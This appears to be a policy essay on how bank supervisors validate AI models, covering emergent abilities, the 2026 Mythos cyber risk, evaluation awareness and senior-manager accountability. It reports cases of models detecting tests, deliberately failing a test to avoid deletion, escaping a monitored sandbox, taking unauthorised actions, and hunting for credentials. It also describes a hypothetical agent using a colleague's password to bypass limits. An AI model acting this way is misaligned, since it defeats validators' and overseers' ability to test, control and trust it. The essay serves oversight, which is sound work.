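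The remedies rely on the same assumption. The PRA expects banks to consider restricting a model when validators find significant deficiencies or errors, or when its performance slips. An extra ability meets neither condition, and the model's summaries may be excellent. The PRA does expect boards to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their most material models. That roughly covers abilities outside the approved use, so a supervisor could ask about them, but the bank lacks a way to find out the answer.

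### Three ways to end up with an unapproved ability

A model may have an ability from the start without anyone knowing. Suppose the summariser can tell from payments to pharmacies and hospital car parks that a customer is probably seriously ill. The validators check whether the summaries are accurate and complete, and the model passes. The model doesn't change afterwards, so nothing triggers change control. At the next revalidation, the validators confirm that their earlier findings still hold. The bank finds out only when an employee reads a summary that mentions a customer's likely cancer treatment.

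Validators could spend a few days asking the model about matters in the files unrelated to complaints. That would probably reveal the guesses about illness, because payment data make them an obvious worry. But it would be much weaker evidence that the model has no other untested abilities, and validators lack a method for ruling those out. A model can fail when asked a plain question but succeed when asked to work step by step, and some models may hide an ability during tests.

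A supplier's update can also add an ability. Change control can respond if the supplier announces the update and the bank judges it material. But the bank then compares the old and new versions on complaint summaries. If the new summaries are slightly better, the bank has good reason to approve the update, even though the comparison doesn't test abilities that summarising doesn't use. A bank that judges materiality by the effect on its own outputs might not test the update at all.

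The PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that the supplier has validated the model to the bank's own standards. The supplier can test for general dangers, but it doesn't know what the bank's complaint files contain. It would help more if the contract gave the bank advance notice of a new version and let it stay on the old one while it tests, although a supplier won't support old versions forever.

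The bank can create an ability itself by giving the model new tools or permissions. Suppose it lets the summariser search the customer database and send emails. The model hasn't changed, but it can now send one customer's details to another. It needs both tools to do this, one to find the details and the other to send them. Ten tools make 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations of two or more, so a bank that tests each tool separately will miss most of what they can do together.

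Change control should work best here, because the bank makes the change and knows when it happens. It is less clear whether a new tool counts as a change to the "model", but the PRA's definition of a model includes a "system", which could reasonably include its tools. The OCC addresses this more directly. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests recording an agent's permissions, including after a material change. But keeping that record is optional.

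### Capability growth and the validation calendar

Suppose the bank validated its summariser in March 2026 and planned to review it again a year later. That same month, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules by playing. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. The whole increase happened between the bank's two annual reviews, about four months before the second was due.

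This does not mean that the bank's summariser improved. The two scores belong to different models, and a bank that kept its March version would still have had the same model in November. The games also do not resemble complaint files. A model that learns games quickly may still write poor summaries, and its score does not measure whether it would guess at a customer's illness.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the ARC Prize results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A bank's own software could bring out more or less of a model's ability than a public test does.

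The benchmark is better evidence of how quickly a list of abilities goes out of date. It measures how well a system handles tasks that are new to it, which is where a validation file is least useful. A bank would do better to revalidate when its suppliers release new versions than on fixed dates.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether models really gain new abilities suddenly or only appear to because of how people test them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside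 a model), then jumped.

Experts can also be wrong about what is holding a model back. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design but about three times as large, later did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If a model has probability p of getting each symbol right, its chance of getting a whole answer of L symbols right is roughly p^L. When p rises smoothly, p^L can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's sums by counting wrong digits,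 the improvement was gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, and some later work supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used measures that give partial credit and still found that performance rose sharply only once a model's training error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. On tasks such as addition, the results fell into separate clusters, again under a measure without a sharp threshold. If that holds for commercial models, a supplier could train two models from the same design and find that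 only one has a particular ability.

A supervisor will face surprises whichever side is right, because much of the harm in banking is all or nothing. A fraudulent payment either goes through or it doesn't. Suppose an attack on a bank takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. An AI system that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 90% it will complete 12%, at 95% it will complete 36%, and at 99% it will complete 82%. A bank that counted only successful attacks would see almost none and then a great many, even if the system had improved steadily at each step.

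Small tests add to the problem. If the bank ran 50 trials of the system that gets each step right 80% of the time, it would more likely than not see no successful attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues' work does suggest scoring each step and running more trials. A bank could do this for any ability it already worries about. But the researchers knew which tasks to rescore because others had already reported jumps on them. Nobody at the bank in the earlier example was tracking how well the summariser could detect illness.

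### How financial authorities responded to Mythos

Financial authorities faced a surprise of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in a letter that Anthropic had used a preview version to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May. He linked the advance to models' ability to complete longer and more complex software tasks. The skills that make a model good at programming, such as using tools and recovering from errors, also help it attack software.

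Financial supervisors learned of this ability from Anthropic rather than discovering it themselves. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it in April and agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. If Anthropic had not disclosed it, supervisors would probably have learned about it much later.

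On 22 April a group that the Bank of England chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance concluded that the financial sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). By 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were more worried. They wrote in a joint statement that leading models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities, at greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to fix vulnerabilities faster and prepare for recovery, but said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

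The European Central Bank (ECB) went further. Buch (2026), the chair of its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of large euro-area banks on 7 July and asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, relied on the EU's existing Digital Operational Resilience Act and described AI as amplifying known risks without creating entirely new ones. To free banks' staff for the work, Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027. The delay left the ECB with less of its regular information while the risk was growing, though the action plans were probably more useful.

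American supervisors moved more slowly. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that they had set no formal expectations on the subject by late May, but that the July letter nevertheless applied to the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. By October, three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026).

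This is fairly good evidence for technology-neutral rules. Operational resilience rules require a bank to withstand disruption whatever its cause, so British and European authorities could act within months without writing new rules. Model approval did not help, because an attacker's model is not in any bank's inventory.

Even with the right rule in place, many banks were unprepared. In November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies in cyber security and technology at 92% of lenders. Nearly three-quarters received poor scores. That month, British regulators proposed guidance on preparing for and recovering from cyberattacks, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026).

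Many banks also had to prepare for an ability they could not examine. TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted access to the most powerful versions of its models, which left banks in the euro area without them. The restriction also kept the models away from criminals, but the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for risks across the EU's financial system, still expected such models to favour attackers in the short to medium term.

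How dangerous the ability is in practice remains uncertain. Bailey wrote that success in a simulated environment does not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target. He also warned against assuming that models' current limits would last, because models had already overcome limits that once seemed important. He expected banks to have many more flaws to repair even without attacks, and each hurried repair could cause an outage.

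A bank can also bring the same ability in through the models it uses itself. Bailey noted that many firms already use the latest models they can get to strengthen their own defences. Suppose a bank approved a coding assistant in January, and the supplier's summer update made it far better at exploiting flaws. The bank's inventory would still list it as a coding assistant. Buch touched on this when she asked banks to review their risk limits in light of their own use of such models and their exposure to other people's.

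### Limiting what a model may do

A bank could reply that it doesn't need to know everything a model can do if it limits what the model can affect. The OCC's tiers follow this reasoning, since they depend more on consequences and autonomy than on technical sophistication. Suppose an agent can refund customers up to £50 at a time, and the payments system blocks everything after the 200th refund of the day. The agent can lose the bank at most £10,000 a day in refunds, however capable it is. If staff check the refunds every morning, the bank can estimate its worst loss without testing the agent's abilities.

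This is a good argument, and it is enough for many uses. It works best when a separate system enforces the limit and the limit applies to something countable, such as money. Buch recommended similar precautions against attackers, such as giving each user and program only the access it needs and dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

But the cap on refunds is itself software. An agent that can find unknown flaws might find one in the payments system, and then it could lose more than £10,000. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences, and an agent working for the bank is already inside them. Anand and colleagues mention a real case in which rogue OpenAI agents were involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

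A low tier can rest on the same assumption. A model that only drafts internal notes could do much more harm than its task suggests if it can run code on the bank's network and has skills like those of Mythos, even though the worst outcome seems to be a bad note. A model's technical sophistication matters a great deal when a bank judges whether a limit will hold, even if it matters little when the bank ranks the consequences of a task.

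Other abilities cause harm without breaking any limit. The summariser could reveal that a customer is ill using only its existing permission to read payment records and write text. A cap on actions would not prevent this, but the bank could limit the model's data instead. If the model received only the text of each complaint, it could not draw conclusions from pharmacy payments, even if nobody had thought of that risk. However, its summaries of complaints about payments would be worse.

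Human approval is more fragile. Suppose a manager has to approve every refund above £50. A new version of the agent might give more convincing reasons for its refunds, or send so many requests that the manager stops reading them closely. The agent's formal permissions would be the same, but the manager would stop fewer bad refunds.

Banks should therefore test their limits again whenever a supplier improves a model. Many already pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Those specialists could try to make the new version of the agent exceed the daily cap in a copy of the payments system that has no connection to the real one. Banks should keep the old version running until the specialists have finished.

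## Can a bank validate a model that behaves differently under test?

Testing a new version before it goes live protects a bank only if the model behaves in the test as it will in use. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to decide which struggling borrowers to let skip a few payments. The bank has written rules on who qualifies, so a wrong refusal is easy to define. The validators invent 500 borrowers who all qualify, and the agent approves every one. They conclude that it will rarely refuse a real borrower who qualifies.

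That conclusion assumes the 500 invented borrowers are a fair sample of the agent's future work. Validation under SS1/23 or SR 26-2 depends on this assumption, and other checks depend on similar ones. Back-testing, which runs a model on past data and compares its output with what happened, assumes that past cases resemble later ones. Outcome testing under the Consumer Duty, in which staff review a selection of customers' cases, assumes that the selected cases resemble the rest.

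Validators of a conventional credit model worry about whether the test borrowers are representative, but not about how the model reacts to being tested, because it receives the same few numbers about an applicant in a test as in use, and the same numbers always produce the same score. An AI agent reads letters, files and replies from other systems, and the invented ones used in a test can differ from real ones in many small ways. If the agent detects these differences, it can behave differently in the test than in use. Back-testing a language model is also less reliable, because the model may have read about the past events in training. A model asked to predict which companies defaulted in 2023 might recall the defaults instead of predicting them.

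### What a clean result is worth

Let p be the share of qualifying borrowers that the agent refuses in use. If the tests are a fair sample and independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. With 500 tests, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.)

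Now suppose the agent refuses 5% of qualifying borrowers in use, but recognises 95% of the tests and gets all of those right. It can fail only on the other 5% of tests, so its failure rate per test is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The validators should expect 1.25 failures in 500 tests instead of 25. The chance that they see none is 0.9975^500, or about 29%. They would then report a failure rate below 0.6% when the true rate is 5%. If 20,000 qualifying borrowers apply each year, the agent would wrongly refuse 1,000 of them.

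The table repeats the calculation for other levels of recognition. The second and third columns assume that the agent fails 5% of the time in use.

| Share of tests recognised | Expected failures in 500 tests | Chance of a clean result | Failure rates in use that a clean result rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | Practically nil | Above 0.6% |
| 80% | 5 | 0.7% | Above 3% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 29% | Above 12% |
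| 99% | 0.25 | 78% | Above 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | None |

More tests would help if the validators knew what share of them the agent recognises. At 95%, they would need 10,000 clean tests to bring the limit back down to 0.6%. But they don't know the share, and recognition is probably not independent from one test to the next. If all 500 cases come from one template, the agent may recognise either all of them or none. If there is a 95% chance that it recognises them all, the expected number of failures is still 1.25, but the validators now get a clean result about 95% of the time. A few dozen cases from a different source would then be much more useful than another 9,500 from the same template, which would barely help.

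### Do models notice tests, and does it change what they do?

Current models often detect that they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A validator who searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have missed nearly every case of this awareness.

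In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a much newer model, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings. The 96% is not directly comparable with the 80%, because a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without concluding that it is.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. The finding came from the lab Neo Research and covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A bank can download many Chinese models and run them itself.

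A model that notices it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

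The researchers then changed what they told the agents. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured changed the results a lot, and naming the wrong thing changed them a lot in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrong.

A model that looks unsafe in a test may be safer in use, so validators can't even treat its test results as an upper limit on how safe it will be in use. They would need to know how the model interpreted the test.

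Some models behave better when they know they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 did when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The line nearly states the test's purpose, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 when OpenAI's plainer statement had no effect, although the models and tasks also differed.

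Deliberate underperformance is a separate matter, and it is important whether the model was told to do it. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform only on questions about dangerous abilities, and both could do so while performing normally on other questions. This is evidence that models can underperform selectively, but little evidence of whether they would do so without an instruction.

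The same applies to much of AISI's work on monitoring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. When researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

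In another of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

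The clearest unprompted case comes from an older experiment, run in 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to O'Brien, o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Because the researchers had planted a reason to fail, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this on its own.

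A bank could accidentally give a model a reason to behave differently under test. Its validation policy may include the error rate at which it withdraws a model, and an agent that searches the bank's documents might find that policy. A simple precaution is to block the agent's access to pass marks and withdrawal rules.

None of these experiments took place in a bank, but the people best placed to judge such tests are also cautious about them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same concern in March. Its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment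 tests.

METR examined part of the August report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

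A bank can take little comfort from the reviewers' main reason for reassurance, which is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model can still refuse 1,000 borrowers a payment break.

An incident at AISI shows that even a good test result can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the newer models noticed the test. Either would explain the improvement, but only the effects of better training would carry over to a bank.

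### The Volkswagen precedent

Car industry regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently under test. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

American and European law already banned "defeat devices" of this kind. Regulators knew manufacturers might use them, because seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled American claims over similar software in 1998. But officials still approved cars mainly through laboratory tests that followed a fixed, published driving pattern.

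Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the problem by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted between about 5 and 35 times the limit. When regulators asked why, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

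The US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers in 2015 that it would add tests they could not predict. The European Union had begun work on road testing before the scandal, and it made road limits binding for new types of car from September 2017. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because road measurements are less precise.

A bank's AI agent might behave like one of these cars even if nobody designed it to. Both American and European rules define a defeat device as an "element of design" that senses driving conditions for the purpose of changing how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use. The agent would fit the last part of this definition but not the rest, because nobody wrote an instruction to treat tests differently. It may have learned to do this in training, where doing well on something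 that looked like a test earned a reward.

A ban on deliberate test detection would deter very little, because a developer whose model learned to recognise tests didn't decide that it should. At Volkswagen, people decided to install software that detected emissions tests, and two of them later went to prison in the United States. Investigators could read the code, the emails and the employees' statements. An AI developer's engineers can't look up the behaviour in the model's billions of parameters.

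Such a model is also harder to repair than Volkswagen's software, which the company could replace. A developer can retrain a model on the tests it failed, but *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated safety training of this sort can fit the model too closely to those tests. The retraining may even teach the model to hide the fault.

Road testing carries over much better than the ban because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The portable equipment measured exhaust emissions, and the reading would have been just as high if the cause had been a poor engine. Road tests later found that many other manufacturers' diesels also emitted too much, for various reasons.

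British bank supervisors can act without a defeat-device ban. An agent that wrongly refuses 5% of borrowers in use is performing badly, however it behaved in the test. Under SS1/23, a bank should monitor for that, and the Consumer Duty covers the harm to the borrowers. But the rules contain no expectation that the bank consider whether a test result depended on the model detecting the test.

A supervisor could fill this small conceptual gap by asking why the bank thinks the model will behave the same way in use as it did under test. The PRA has had suitable occasions to ask. In October 2025 it discussed with 21 firms how SS1/23 applies to AI, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

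The bank would struggle to show that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of a test, because no known method reliably establishes this. Supervision falls short mainly because that method is missing. In the United States, SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, but extending the guidance to our agent would still leave validators without a reliable test.

### Sampling live decisions

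A bank can come closest to testing the agent in real use by checking decisions it has already made for real borrowers. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of qualifying borrowers, a random sample of 59 qualifying borrowers' cases has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, and a sample of 200 should include about ten. A test with 500 invented cases could easily reveal none if the agent behaves differently under test.

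The bank should pick the cases after the agent has decided them, so that nothing identifies them beforehand. Reviewers can still miss errors, and if they spot only half of the wrong refusals, they need about 120 cases instead of 59. Detecting a failure that occurs once in a thousand decisions takes about 3,000 cases.

The drawback is that the agent has to make real decisions before anyone can check them. This is tolerable for payment breaks, because the bank can phone a wrongly refused borrower the next day and apologise. It can also start with a few hundred borrowers, perhaps within the FCA's live testing service. But it would be reckless to use live decisions to test whether an agent sends large payments to the right account.

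Reviewers should compare the agent's decisions with the borrowers' records and give less weight to its explanations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where agents may work, and describes how monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. But AISI's tests suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

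Maths problems are at most a rough guide to other work, but a clerk probably needs less than 40 minutes to check whether a borrower qualifies for a payment break. An agent might settle the whole question without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor is watching, as 凤凰网 reported.

Monitoring is still useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. AISI considers them most useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. Wrongly refusing one borrower is easy to conceal and takes little reasoning, which is another reason to check the refusals themselves.

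### Building tests from real work

A bank can also make its tests more like real use. In 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model failed in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

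Our bank could replay last year's real requests for payment breaks. They contain the misspellings, missing pages and odd circumstances that validators tend not to invent. Staff would have to remove names and account numbers first, which could make the files look artificial. Replaying also gets difficult when an agent works in several steps. If it asks for a payslip that last year's clerk never requested, nobody knows what the borrower would have sent.

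Running the agent in parallel with staff avoids some of this. For a month, the agent could record a decision on each new request as it arrives, while a clerk makes the decision that counts. The cases are real and current, and the agent's mistakes harm nobody. This works well for an agent that only recommends decisions, but one that normally sends letters and changes accounts might detect that its actions have no effect.

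OpenAI no longer relies on a single kind of test. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and adversarial audits that stress-test a model's alignment. It discusses evaluation awareness as part of the broader problem of whether test results hold outside the test. A bank's validation file mostly resembles the fixed tests.

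### Comparing test and live behaviour

Suppose the bank finds no wrong refusals in 500 tests and ten in a sample of 200 live cases. If the agent had the same failure rate in both, the chance of all ten failures being among the live cases would be about three in a million. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that the agent recognised the tests. The live borrowers may just have had more complicated finances.

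To find out, the validators could rerun each of the ten live cases several times as a test, with the details unchanged. If the agent keeps refusing, the invented borrowers were too easy. If it approves them, the test setting probably changed its behaviour. This is slow, but it needs nothing from the developer.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sketches a check for sandbagging that works before launch. A program writes 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label calling it a safety evaluation and once without. A second model marks the answers out of ten. If the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the result counts as evidence of sandbagging.

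A bank can easily run this check on every new version of a model, but a clean result is weak evidence, because a model that treats both runs as tests will behave the same in both. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that a bare label may change nothing even in a model that reacts strongly to a test's apparent purpose. A bank could add versions of the test that name different aims, such as speed, fairness to borrowers or obedience to the rules. If the refusal rate changes with the stated aim, the original result depended on the wording.

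### What a developer can add

Developers can do checks that their customers can't, so a bank could ask its supplier how the model's behaviour in tests compared with its behaviour in real use, a comparison OpenAI has begun to track. It could also ask which failures appeared only after the supplier's own staff started using the model, and whether outsiders examined the model.

The outsiders' access matters a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. In November the research group Transluce agreed to put staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). A bank should give such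 a review more weight than one based on the developer's own report, though six weeks is short and the model may change soon afterwards.

Some methods require retraining the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers trained several models to underperform on certain tests, and another team could not reliably identify them. However, a small amount of extra training on correct answers consistently brought out the models' full ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A bank that has downloaded a model could try this itself, but one that rents access would normally need the supplier's help.

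The method is also better suited to testing a model's ability than its behaviour. It could reveal that a model is much better at finding software flaws than it showed under test, but the bank could not use it to learn how often an agent that plainly knows the rules on payment breaks will ignore them.

Chen and colleagues try to predict bad behaviour from the training data, before there is a model to test. They built more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. For each question, a forecaster had to say whether training on the data would make the failure significantly more common. Leading AI models did little better than chance when asked directly. The researchers' own system has an AI model read the data and combines its ratings with past failure rates. It was right 69.7% of the time on a balanced set of questions, where guessing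 would score 50%.

This approach largely avoids the problem because a model can't adjust its behavior to a test that takes place before its training. But the test requires the training data, and a bank rarely sees what its supplier trained on. The bank does have the old decision letters and call transcripts it uses to adapt a model to its own work. At 69.7%, the forecasts are too unreliable for approving a model, but they could help the bank decide which of those letters somebody should read first.

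## Who answers for an AI agent that acts on its own?

A bank that cannot fully test an AI agent may still use it, with limits and human checks. If the agent then does something harmful, British supervisors will ask who should have prevented it. Their main tool is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis because regulators had found it hard to hold individual bankers responsible. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

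### How the regime assigns responsibility

Senior managers, such as the chief executive, the finance director and the head of risk, need a regulator's approval before they start work. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. Below them, certified staff hold jobs in which they could do significant harm. Their firm must confirm every year that they are fit for the role. Conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care, apply to both groups and nearly everyone else at the firm.

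If a firm breaks a rule, its regulator can act against a senior manager if it also proves that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The standard is what the regulator could reasonably expect of someone in that position. The regulator can fine the manager, publish a criticism, restrict the manager's work or ban the manager from the industry. It can also punish junior staff who break the conduct rules themselves.

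The PRA applied this standard to technology after the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018 and the platform failed. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not made sure that the bank got enough evidence that its main IT supplier was ready. The PRA fined him £81,620 in 2023, after TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without evidence would be in a similar position.

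PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology, provided that accountability is clear and oversight works. But the conduct rules require a senior manager to delegate to an "appropriate person", and an AI agent is not a person. The natural reading is that a manager who gives work to an agent is using a tool and stays responsible for the result.

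No senior manager has to take responsibility for AI as such. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this among the main uncertainties for British firms, which have to decide for themselves who is accountable. Firms must certify the people who approve a trading algorithm or monitor whether it complies with the rules, but no equivalent role exists for someone who approves an agent that makes payments.

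### A harmful payment within the agent's permissions

Suppose a British bank allows its AI treasury agent to lend spare cash overnight to any of twenty approved banks, up to £50 million each. One evening, one of the twenty offers an unusually high interest rate because other lenders have stopped dealing with it. The agent, staying within every limit, lends it £50 million, and the borrower fails the next morning.

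The PRA would first have to establish that the bank broke a rule. Ineffective risk management is a breach, even though a loss alone is not, and the bank's limits did not cover the risk of a borrower getting into trouble. The PRA would then check the statements of responsibilities to find the responsible manager, probably the finance director, who oversees the treasury, although the head of risk may have set the limits.

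Finally, the PRA would ask whether the finance director took reasonable steps. An experienced human treasurer knows that a very high rate is a warning, so nobody needed to write that into the limits. A finance director who replaced the treasurer with an agent and kept the same limits would have removed that safeguard without noticing. The PRA would have a fairly good case.

### A payment that exceeds the permissions

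Now suppose the agent has reached its limit with all twenty banks and still has cash to place. It finds a colleague's password in a shared folder, uses it to log in to a second payments system that doesn't enforce the limits, and sends £80 million to a bank that nobody approved.

A breach might be easier to prove this time, because the bank had a limit and it failed. It would be harder to say who was responsible. The finance director oversaw the agent, the chief operating officer was responsible for passwords, and the agent's tendency to use whatever it finds came from its developer.

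Whether either manager took reasonable steps would depend largely on what they could have foreseen. A manager would now find it much harder than a few years ago to argue that nobody expects software to look for a colleague's password. In September, Anthropic (2026) noted that its earlier published reports on its models had already described one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, searching for users' credentials. As developers publish more such cases, regulators can expect managers to guard against more of them.

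### Does the firm always answer?

The FCA holds that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible when an AI system acts autonomously, whether the firm built the system or bought it (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). It expects firms to be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. David Geale, an FCA official, had already told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers (Aveni, *AI agents and the SMCR*, 2026).

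This position is right about the firm. A bank cannot escape a fine by blaming its software, and nobody has to decide whether software can be at fault.

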